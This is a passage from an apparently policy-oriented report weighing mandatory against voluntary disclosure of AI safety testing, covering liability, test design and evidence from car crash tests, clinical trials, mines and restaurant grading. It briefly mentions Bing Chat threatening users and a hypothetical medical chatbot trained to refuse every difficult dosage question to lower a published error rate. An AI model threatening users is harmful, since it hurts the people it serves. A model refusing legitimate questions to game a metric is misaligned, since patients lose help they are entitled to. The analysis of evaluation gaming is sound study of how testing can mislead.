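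The example favors voluntary disclosure by assuming that every developer faces the same testing cost, so nobody with a bad result can pass as untested. If half the developers can't run the test at any reasonable price and the rest can run it for $0.05, then out of every four developers, two don't test, one publishes a good result and one hides a bad one. Buyers can't tell the three silent developers apart, so they expect the average harm, about $0.53. Each of the three earns about $0.054. That makes the test worth about $0.098, more than it costs, so developers who can run it still do. But the total is $0.13, less than the $0.135 that a mandate yields with no testing at all. Too many people buy the risky model, and too few buy the untested ones, which are safer on average than buyers expect.

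Polinsky and Shavell's own examples also favor a mandate in some cases and voluntary disclosure in others. In one pair, a product causes either 4 or 6 units of harm. When the higher figure has a 20% chance, a mandate produces more total value (0.79 against 0.70). When it has a 75% chance, voluntary disclosure is slightly better (0.163 against 0.15), because no company will pay for the test under a mandate. They found no simple rule for which regime is better in general. Schweizer's *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* finds that people preparing to negotiate a contract may gather too little information even when they are free to hide it. The theory therefore shows that a mandate can backfire, but not that it usually will.

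### How liability changes the result

Polinsky and Shavell then let injured customers sue. Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model, courts set that standard correctly and every company meets it, so none has to pay. Buyers still bear the remaining harm and want to know about it, so the earlier conclusions still hold.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't mind how risky the product is, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory or voluntary. The risk still matters to the company, which has to pay the damages. In the example, an untested model would carry an expected $0.40 in damages per sale. The developer would charge $0.70, sell to 30% of potential buyers and earn $0.09. It would earn $0.25 if it knew the model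 was safe and $0.01 if it knew the model was risky. These profits are the same as before, so the test is worth $0.04 under either disclosure rule. Voluntary disclosure therefore loses its advantage, and a developer that would have to pay $0.05 for the test still skips it.

The negligence model only considers care taken during manufacture. A court could also decide that a careful AI developer would have tested for a known danger, in which case not testing would itself create liability. Friehe and Schulte's *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability* finds that, when a product needs a regulator's approval, a company that is liable for all the harm may gather too much information about risk, while a company that is liable for only part of it may gather too much or too little. Partial liability is the more realistic case for catastrophic AI risks, because no company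 can pay out more than it owns.

EU countries must put stricter liability rules, set out in the revised Product Liability Directive, into national law by 9 December 2026, according to JD Supra's *Germany*. A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law* explains that courts will be able to order a defendant to hand over technical documentation, and will presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. Germany's draft law would let courts issue such orders on fairly weak grounds, and Freshfields (2026) expects the risk of litigation to rise. In technically complex cases, a court may presume both that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that each is likely. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) calls AI systems "prime candidates" for this treatment.

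These rules give a developer reasons both to test and to avoid testing. In complex cases, a developer with no test records would find it hard to rebut a presumption that its model was defective. But a developer with a record of a bad result may have to give it to the claimant's lawyers. The need to rebut the presumption probably matters more to a developer that expects to be sued, while one that thinks a lawsuit unlikely may worry more about keeping records of bad results.

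### Why AI developers may test anyway

The companies in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model can respond to a bad result only by changing the price. AI developers can retrain their models, add filters or restrict access, and they often run tests to find out what needs fixing.

If the developer in the example can make a risky model safe for $0.10 per potential buyer, but only after a test has shown what is wrong, then under a mandate it earns $0.25 when the test finds no problem. When the test finds one, the developer repairs the model, publishes the improved result and earns $0.15. The average is $0.20, against $0.09 without testing, so the test is worth $0.11 to the developer. It will pay $0.05 for the test, and would do so even if the repair cost as much as $0.22. Total value rises to $0.275, about twice the value without testing. The objection therefore applies mainly to problems that developers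 can't fix at a tolerable cost. For example, bias caused by a shortage of recorded speech is easier to fix than a tendency to deceive supervisors, if nobody knows how to train that tendency out.

The five-cent test is also very expensive, at more than half the profit from an untested model. With these numbers, a mandate deters only tests that cost more than 44% of that profit. For a developer that expected to earn $500 million from a model without testing it, that would be more than $220 million. A set of virology questions, or a few weeks of attempts to break into a simulated network, should cost far less. Delay may be a bigger burden than the expense, if a test holds up a launch while a competitor releases its own model.

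Much also depends on what buyers assume about an untested model. In the example, they assume it is average. If a bank or a government department refuses to buy untested models, or treats them as risky, a developer that doesn't test earns only $0.01. The test is then worth $0.12 even under a mandate. Polinsky and Shavell note that buyers would have reason for some suspicion if companies knew something about their products before testing, because those with the most to fear would be the least likely to test. AI developers do have such knowledge, since they watch a model throughout its training.

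If buyers have never thought of a danger, however, they treat the untested model as safe, and the developer earns $0.25. If it must publish what it finds, testing cuts its average profit to $0.13, so it would refuse even a free test. With voluntary disclosure, it would lose only the cost of the test, since it could keep quiet about a bad result. An engineer who wanted to investigate out of curiosity or conscience would therefore face less resistance. A mandate thus seems most likely to suppress research into new and unfamiliar risks, which are often the ones most worth investigating. The effect may not last long, because once one developer publishes a finding, buyers will start asking the others about it.

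Voluntary disclosure creates little incentive to test for harm that falls mostly on outsiders. If buyers bear only $0.20 of the $0.80, and nobody else can sue, the test is worth $0.0025 under a mandate and at most $0.045 under voluntary disclosure. Both amounts are less than the test costs, so nobody tests under either rule. It is therefore hard to argue that, for catastrophic risks, a mandate destroys an incentive that buyers would have provided. Any incentive to test has to come mainly from law, reputation or the convictions of the people who run the company.

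There is little direct evidence on any of this. The closest measurement from another industry is in Kao and Cunningham's *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (2026). In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended an exemption that had kept some reports of medical device injuries and malfunctions from the public, and released 6 million of them. Innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%. Kao and Cunningham attribute most of the fall to what companies learned about their competitors' products, and less of it to companies losing the ability to withhold bad news about their own, which is the effect that drives Polinsky and Shavell's result. The comparison is loose because the study measures innovation rather than testing, and because a manufacturer can't avoid reports of problems with devices already on the market as easily as it can avoid running a test.

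### Deliberate ignorance without a mandate

The economic models compare a mandate with a world in which companies can test freely and keep the results to themselves. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, doubt that companies without a mandate behave this way. They argue that a company that isn't required to document dangers has a reason to avoid writing them down, since a court may later order it to produce the documents.

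A guide for businesses from the legal website FindLaw warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may implicate the company in a lawsuit. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1981 California appeal decision, concerned the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture when it was hit from behind. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and they became evidence against the company. A manager could learn from this case to fix such faults, since Ford's real trouble was that it sold the car anyway, but could also learn not to run the crash test, or at least not to write up the results.

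We can't tell from one legal guide and one lawsuit how often companies act on this advice. Even so, the argument reveals a weakness in the case for voluntary disclosure, which assumes that a company can safely hide a bad result. In the original five-cent test, when no other developer is testing, a developer that hides a bad result earns $0.09, which is $0.08 more than it would earn by publishing. If concealment will eventually cost it $0.08 in expected damages and lost reputation, it gains nothing by hiding the result. The test is then worth $0.04, the same as under a mandate. The more likely lawyers or journalists are to obtain the file, the less a mandate reduces the incentive to test.

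Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* reaches a related conclusion about harm that nobody could have discovered until some customers had suffered it. If the seller is strictly liable for such harm, it may test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair the product before the public notices. But it may also test too little, for fear that a whistleblower will leak a bad result. Casper and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers, which in Lee's model could make a company more reluctant to test unless another rule required testing.

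Technology companies have faced accusations of this kind of avoidance. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research into harm to children in virtual reality. Meta rejected the allegations. No law required Meta to publish such studies, but it knew they could leak, because in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, had given internal studies of its social networks to the press. If the allegations are true, fear of exposure can lead a company to restrict research even without a disclosure mandate. The allegations don't show whether a mandate would have made the problem better or worse, and they don't concern pre-release testing of AI models.

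Casper and colleagues' main AI example involves secrecy rather than a refusal to test. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions that led to it. Other developers therefore missed a useful lesson, although Microsoft may have investigated thoroughly in private.

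Individuals also avoid inconvenient knowledge, so managers plausibly do too. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) cites experiments by Dana and colleagues in which people made choices that affected a stranger's payment. When participants could remain unsure of that effect, some used the uncertainty as an excuse to be selfish while still appearing fair. Similarly, a manager who never orders a bioweapons test can truthfully say that the company has no evidence of danger. A court applying SB 53 might excuse that statement as reasonable and made in good faith, unless it decided that the company should have looked for evidence.

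### Private results and compulsory tests

Keeping test results from the public is one way to reduce developers' fear of testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses reviews by outside evaluators whom a developer agrees to host. If nothing about the review becomes public, developers may be more willing to take part, but they face no public pressure to fix what the evaluators find.

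Confidential reports to a regulator, like those California collects, are a compromise. Buyers don't see a bad result, so it doesn't lower the price they will pay, and the developer can still advertise a good one. But if the regulator responds to bad results by demanding expensive repairs, the developer still has a reason not to run the test.

The alternative is to make the test compulsory. Casper and colleagues' proposals include a duty to carry out risk assessments as well as to report them, which is part of their answer to the economists' objection. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but they doubt it can, because regulators know too little about what is worth testing and what it would cost. In the example, a testing mandate raises total value if the test costs $0.05 but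 lowers it if the test costs $0.07, and a regulator might struggle to tell which case applied.

American safety rules show that control over testing tends to be partial. Polinsky and Shavell point out that bicycle manufacturers had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and didn't have to test how long the brake cables would last. Mattress makers had to expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes but didn't have to check whether the smoke was poisonous. The EU's duty to evaluate the most capable AI models is broader than either rule because it calls for state-of-the-art methods rather than one named procedure, but it also gives the developer more say over what counts as a sufficient test.

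## Choosing favourable tests and reporting selectively

A developer that tests its model chooses which tests to run, how hard to probe the model, and which results to publish. Most disclosure requirements leave much of this to the developer, which can use any of these choices to make the model look safer without changing it.

A developer testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon could give the model multiple-choice questions about virology, or watch novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. It could ask each question once, or spend weeks on elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do by improving the prompts, adding tools and allowing repeated attempts. If it tested several versions of the model, it could report only the least alarming result.

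A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring, so a developer that makes little effort to get good answers out of its model will tend to get the low score it was hoping for.

### Why sellers prefer easy tests

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, analyze a seller who privately chooses a test and then decides whether to publish the result. Sometimes the test yields no result the seller can prove, perhaps because it isn't finished in time for the sale, so a seller with a bad result can claim to have none. Buyers know this, but they learn which test the seller chose only if the seller publishes the result.

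Suppose an AI model is worth 20, 40, 60 or 80 points to buyers, depending on how safe it is. Each value is equally likely, and the developer doesn't know which is right. A safety test produces no usable result one time in five, so its five possible outcomes (no result, 20, 40, 60 and 80) are equally likely. The developer chooses a pass mark and, if the model reaches it, can publish a certificate stating that mark.

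| Pass mark | Chance of a certificate | Value to buyers with a certificate | Value to buyers without one | Typical error in buyers' valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 60% | 60 | 35 | 19 |
| **60** | 40% | 70 | 36.7 | 15 |
| **80** | 20% | 80 | 42.5 | 17 |

(The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between what buyers think a model is worth and its true value.)

If buyers expect every developer to use the hardest test, they value a model without a certificate at 42.5. A developer that uses that test gets a certificate one time in five, and buyers then value its model at 80, so its average valuation is 50. If it quietly switches to a test with a pass mark of 40, it gets a certificate three times in five. Buyers can see the lower mark on a certified model, so they value it at only 60. But they still value the model at 42.5 if it has no certificate, because they don't know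 the developer used the easier test. The developer's average valuation therefore rises to 53.

Once buyers realize that developers have switched to the easy test, they value a model without a certificate at 35. Developers now earn an average of 50 with the easy test, 49 with a pass mark of 60 and 44 with a pass mark of 80, so none of them wants to switch back. They earn the same on average as before, but buyers know less about the models.

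A more detailed test wouldn't help the developer either. If the developer could publish exact scores of 40, 60 and 80, it would earn 60 on average when it published, the same as with a plain certificate. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that simple pass/fail tests will tend to dominate when they are cheaper or more likely to produce a result. But sellers don't choose meaningless tests. In the example, the developer would earn only 47 with a test that no model could fail, and in the general theory, sellers prefer accurate tests to noisy ones if the two are otherwise alike.

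A regulator could reduce the typical error from 19 to 15 by banning pass marks below 60, because developers would then choose 60 rather than 80. If testing is costly, a suitable minimum standard can also save money, because fewer sellers find the test worth taking.

This theory concerns voluntary disclosure. If a law made every developer name its test and publish the result, a developer could no longer present a failure as a missing result, and in the theory it would have no reason to prefer an easy test. A real mandate may not achieve this, since a developer might describe a bad run as a pilot or stop a test early. Readers may also see that an AI model passed a test but not consider how hard the test was. Easy tests would then be even more attractive to developers than they are in the theory, where buyers correctly give less weight to a pass on an easy test.

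Two extensions of the theory apply to AI developers, with opposite implications. In one, sellers who privately know that their product is good, as some AI developers will, choose harder tests to stand out. In the other, sellers who lose more from a bad impression than they gain from a good one choose easier tests. A developer may be in that position if a worrying result would force it to delay a launch or add expensive safeguards.

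Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, make a similar argument without the mathematics. They suggest that AI companies may want to develop safety tests themselves in order to shape them. Shaping a test could be harmless, as when a company designs it to fit an existing workflow, but it could also produce a test that looks rigorous but is easy to pass. Paying an outside firm to write the test solves only part of the problem, because companies may prefer to hire firms that write easier tests.

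Delaney and colleagues describe an incentive to weaken tests, but they don't show that any company has deliberately done so. They also say developers have a reason to test well, because working out how to get the best performance from a model can teach them how to build a more useful product.

### How hard to push the model

The number of attempts a test allows can greatly change the result. If a model solves a task one time in ten, it will usually fail a test that allows a single attempt. With ten independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving the task at least once. Someone planning a cyberattack can often keep trying, so the higher figure may be a better measure of the danger.

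According to Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, counting one attempt per task. When the company recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it rose to about 0.72.

Different testers can also get different results from the same model. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model, while the independent evaluator METR had reported 0.51. Anthropic says the two scores are not directly comparable, but the gap between them was far larger than the improvement Anthropic measured in the model's successor, which scored 0.24.

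Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that weak elicitation can hide a lot of capability, but not how often it does. They also don't show bad faith, since DeepMind produced the higher figure itself, and a company can under-test a model simply because good elicitation takes skilled people and time.

The format of the questions can also affect whether a new model appears more capable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on laboratory problems in virology, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model seemed no more capable. When the test's creators later required the models to identify every correct answer,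 o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden the improvement. The creators published their recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored their advice.

Tests of a model's behavior can be just as sensitive. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models' safety scores in different software setups, including map-reduce, which splits a task into pieces and combines the answers. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, map-reduce lowered the rate of safe answers by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer could publish an accurate score from the plain setup that would be of little use to a customer using map-reduce.

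### Publishing the best result

A developer can make a model look better without changing it by running the same test many times and publishing only the best result. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in five has an 11% chance of getting through a ten-prompt test without a mistake. If the developer repeats the test 20 times with fresh prompts, the chance of getting at least one perfect result rises to 90%.

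The best evidence of this kind of selection in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a ranking that developers advertise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies enter many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions entered between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten by Google.

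To measure what a company could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. The gap was small enough to be chance, but four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company that published only the better score would have gained four places by luck. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

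A margin of 20 points implies a random error of roughly ten points in each score. The best of ten identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. The paper's own simulation, in which the versions differ in quality, produces larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

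Choosing among versions can be legitimate, because developers usually finish training with several candidates and customers benefit if the company releases the best one. The score misleads to the extent that luck raised the winner's score, or if the company releases a different version from the one it entered. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, though the result of the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the site. The Arena measures what users like rather than what is safe, but reporting only the best of several scores would inflate a safety result in the same way.

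Developers can also test one version of a model and sell another. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer access to their models online. Seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that customers were using the model the company had tested. Companies can change a model's instructions or filters after release without changing its name. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or banned some competitive uses in ways that could discourage independent testing.

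### How completely system cards describe their tests

A careful reader could allow for an easy test or a lucky run if the system card described the testing fully. Reed and colleagues checked three cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a reporting checklist they had helped write. They chose companies whose reports were among the most detailed.

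Of the 23 criteria assessed, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one card, and the other seven by none. No card gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or a clear statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether any result would have counted as a failure.

The cards also differed in what they left out. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. Gemini's card compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was improving but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder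 version of one test.

These differences suggest that secrecy explains only some of the omissions. A company may have good reason not to publish a question about making a pathogen more dangerous, but there seems to be no security reason to leave out human scores that its rivals report. Reed and colleagues thought that reporting had become more detailed over time, and the cards they studied are now more than a year old.

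*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, found much larger gaps. It compiled more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. It also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark. Outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none.

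Those settings can affect the score. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in just over half the cases. These figures don't apply directly to system cards, because most of the benchmarks measure general ability rather than safety, and independent reporting was more common for safety.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models and found the biggest gaps in safety information, especially on tests for deception, false statements and risks to children. The scores are rough, partly because developers organize their documents differently. In a sample of these documents, information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings.

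None of these studies can show how many bad results companies chose to leave out. A card may be incomplete because the company rushed, had no agreed standards to follow or wanted to hide something, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

### When the design follows the test

In the examples so far, the developer changed how the model looked without changing the model. Publishing a score can also lead a developer to change the model itself, which is the purpose of a disclosure duty, but the developer may improve only what the test measures.

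For example, in 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the front corner on the driver's side. It published the ratings, and manufacturers changed their designs until many models earned the top rating, "good".

In 2016 the IIHS tested whether passengers were as safe as drivers. According to its *Small overlap gap* (2016), researchers took seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side at the same speed, 40 miles an hour. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed at a good level. Gardner Web's *IIHS May Add "Small Overlap" Crash Test for Passenger Side* reports that three others were one grade lower, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester were "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4 was "poor".

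A buyer could not have found this out by looking. The RAV4 and the Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides, but some of the other models looked the same on both sides and still performed differently from one side to the other in IIHS's tests.

The driver-side test had still improved protection for drivers, and nothing in the results suggests that passengers had become less safe. But manufacturers had not extended the improvement to passengers, who also needed it. Mays, in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, cites federal data showing that people in the front passenger seat accounted for about 17% of vehicle occupant deaths in 2013.

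The institute responded by extending the test to the passenger side. From the 2018 model year, a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side result to win the institute's highest award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that the institute found no glaring structural weakness on the passenger side when it tested midsize cars in 2017. This may reflect the new requirement, or midsize cars may have been better than small SUVs all along.

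Hospitals can improve a published figure without improving care. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart-bypass surgery. If a surgeon operates each year on 80 low-risk patients, 1% of whom die, and 20 high-risk patients, 10% of whom die, the overall death rate is 2.8%. The surgeon could cut it to 1% by turning away the high-risk patients. The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a doctor who examines a patient can notice risks that the adjustment misses.

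*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients after the report cards appeared. On balance, health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. An AI developer that had to publish how often its medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose could respond similarly. It could train the chatbot to refuse every difficult question about dosage, which would lower the published rate but leave people with complicated illnesses without help.

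Training an AI model on a test can raise its score on that test while barely improving its performance on other tasks. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

A higher published score can therefore mean several things, and further testing is often the only way to tell which is true. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse 500 published requests for help with biological weapons. If the model also refuses new requests of the same kind, it has become safer in that respect, though it may still help with chemical weapons, just as the SUVs were made safer for the driver but not the passenger. But if it answers the original requests when someone rewords them, the model is little safer than before,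 despite its higher score.

### Standard tests, hidden tests and full reporting

Requiring every developer to use the same test would stop them from choosing versions that suit them and make models easier to compare. A suitable pass mark could also correct the bias towards easy tests that DeMarzo and colleagues describe. But a standard test gives every developer the same narrow target, and it quickly becomes outdated. Reed and colleagues suspect that o3 and o1 got the same virology score because the easier version of the test could no longer distinguish between strong models.

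A less rigid approach is to standardize the report and leave the choice of test open. Reed and colleagues' checklist does this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also proposes a scorecard that would list a model's safety scores for each setup in which customers might use it. Adding the number of questions or the human scores takes a developer very little work. But a complete description of an easy test helps only readers who can recognize that the test was easy.

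Developers find it harder to design for a test they can't see in advance. The IIHS randomly chooses which side of a car's roof to test, so a manufacturer that strengthened only one side would risk having the weaker side tested. The AI equivalent is a held-out test, whose questions an evaluator keeps secret. This protects against memorized answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions' quality. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing at least one example, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

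Keeping tests private doesn't guarantee more accurate scores either. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which six AI developers compete over 40 rounds. For each of 13 benchmarks, they measured the gap between a model's score and how well the model served the customers who most needed the skills it tested. In runs where language models made the developers' decisions, replacing public tests with private ones narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three.

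The gap could widen because the private tests weighted the same skills differently. For example, the private test of clinical reasoning gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, at which the simulated developers were stronger. Their scores rose, although their models were no more useful to clinicians.

The simulation provides weaker evidence on whether private tests change what developers build. In the runs where fixed rules made the decisions, the change in scoring accounted for more than 90% of the effect, and the models' abilities hardly changed on most benchmarks. The researchers also chose the weights and did not tell the simulated developers to aim for the private tests. They propose a further simulation in which a regulator forces developers to reveal internal test results or how they divide their research budgets. They have not run it, so the study provides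 no evidence on whether a disclosure mandate would reduce gaming.

A more direct remedy for selective reporting is to publish every run. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish all scores permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. The Arena could enforce this because every test runs on its own site. A regulator has no record of the tests a developer runs on its own computers, so it would need outside auditors or employees willing to report missing results.

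Publishing every test result would also produce a lot of clutter. Developers test models constantly during training, and many runs fail because of a software bug or a badly written prompt. A reader faced with thousands of results might miss the few that matter, and developers might run fewer exploratory tests if they had to publish them all.

A narrower rule could require developers to register their main safety tests in advance, state what results would worry them, and report every run of those tests on the version they release. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing such warning signs beforehand but letting companies revise their interpretation as they learn more. The practice would be new to most of the field. Reuel and colleagues found no links to preregistered plans for any of the 635 benchmarks in their collection.

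## What safety and quality disclosure changed in other industries

Medical researchers have registered clinical trials in advance since about 2000, so some evidence exists of what registration changes. Governments have also required companies to publish accident records, pollution figures, hygiene grades and ingredients. Some of these laws covered one group of companies but not a similar group, so economists can compare the two to estimate the effect of requiring disclosure.

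### Naming the main result in advance

In 2000 the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers describe a trial before they know its results. They name the primary outcome, the measurement they will use to judge whether the drug worked, such as the number of heart attacks within five years. Researchers who find no effect on heart attacks can still report that the drug lowered blood pressure, but readers can see that blood pressure was not the primary outcome.

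*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been free to present that as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 could have looked like successes, about the same share as before 2000.

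Researchers had registered all the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. For instance, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, so a new drug could add less benefit. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, industry sponsorship and a switch from placebos to rival treatments, and neither accounted for the drop.

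If registration does explain the change, it limited what researchers could claim and gave doctors better grounds for choosing what to prescribe, but it did not make any drug better or worse. A similar rule for AI developers could make system cards more reliable without making any model safer.

### Safety records that were already public

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. Congress was then working on the Dodd-Frank Act, a law about banks and financial markets, and added a section on mine safety. Companies that own American mines and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must now list each mine's serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, most of these companies must announce it within four business days.

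All of this was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, had posted its findings online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and it often listed a mine under a subsidiary's name rather than its parent company's. For example, Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company, owned several mines through an energy company that owned 89.9% of another energy company.

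Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, could therefore isolate the effect of showing investors facts that were already known. For citations, they compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to make the new disclosures with about 23,500 whose owners did not file with the SEC. Citations per inspection hour fell by 11% in the first group relative to the second. Injuries fell by 13%.

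Coal miners at the affected companies also produced less per hour, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This drop suggests that the mines changed how they worked, because rewording reports alone would not have reduced output.

Inspectors might write milder citations when they know that serious ones will appear in financial reports, but Christensen and colleagues found no rise in the minor citations that companies don't have to report. Injury counts don't depend on inspectors' judgment, although mines report their own injuries and might have become more reluctant to do so. The explosion might also have alarmed companies with public shareholders more than it alarmed private owners, but the two groups had responded alike to a 2006 law that followed earlier disasters and applied to every mine.

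Some of the pressure may have come from investors. On average, a company's shares fell by 0.41% when it announced an imminent danger. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $41 million, more than a quarter of the $152 million in fines that MSHA imposed on the whole industry in 2011. Mutual funds also cut their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Senior executives had to certify the reports that now listed the citations, so they could no longer easily say they hadn't known about them.

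Amendments that Congress passed in 1996 require water utilities to give customers a yearly report listing any violations of drinking-water standards, starting with those in 1998. Utilities had already been reporting violations to the government for years, so this law, too, mostly gave existing information to a new audience.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts utilities and estimated that the requirement to mail the report to customers cut total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell more, by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure laws.

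The law requires utilities with up to 500 customers to supply the report only on request. Those with more must publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with 10,000 or more must mail it. A later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), matched utilities above each threshold with smaller ones that had the same kind of ownership and water source and a similar record. After the law took effect, yearly health violations fell by 23 per 1,000 utilities above the publishing threshold and rose by 16 per 1,000 among their smaller matches. The difference, 39, is the raw estimate of the law's effect, against about 127 violations a year beforehand. With further controls, the study estimated a reduction of about 33%, which lasted for at least the four years it covered.

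The requirement to publish a report seemed to matter most. Mailing it or posting it online added little that could be measured reliably. The Massachusetts study could not have detected this, because it had too few utilities in each size group to separate the effects of the delivery methods.

Customers probably did not force the improvement. Nearly all these utilities are local monopolies, and people drink so little of the water they buy that switching to bottled water would barely reduce sales. If customers had complained to officials, the effect would probably have varied with their incomes, education or politics, but it did not. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that utilities learned to prevent violations and changed their procedures, though the researchers had no data on those procedures.

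They also could not rule out that utilities became better at avoiding bad samples. Suppose a utility breaks the rule when more than 5% of a month's samples contain bacteria. Three bad samples out of 40, or 7.5%, would be a violation. If the utility then takes 30 more samples from its cleanest pipes and none contain bacteria, the share drops to 4.3% and the violation disappears. Earlier research in Massachusetts had found utilities sampling strategically, but checking for it nationally would have meant reading paper files for more than 46,000 utilities. The federal data are also incomplete, since states correctly report only about 76% of health violations.

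### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a card with a letter grade after each hygiene inspection, and many of its cities soon required restaurants to display the card in the window.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A took in 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. This last result mattered most because more lenient inspections could have raised the scores but could not have reduced hospital admissions.

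Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified, and showed that the evidence for that fall did not hold up.

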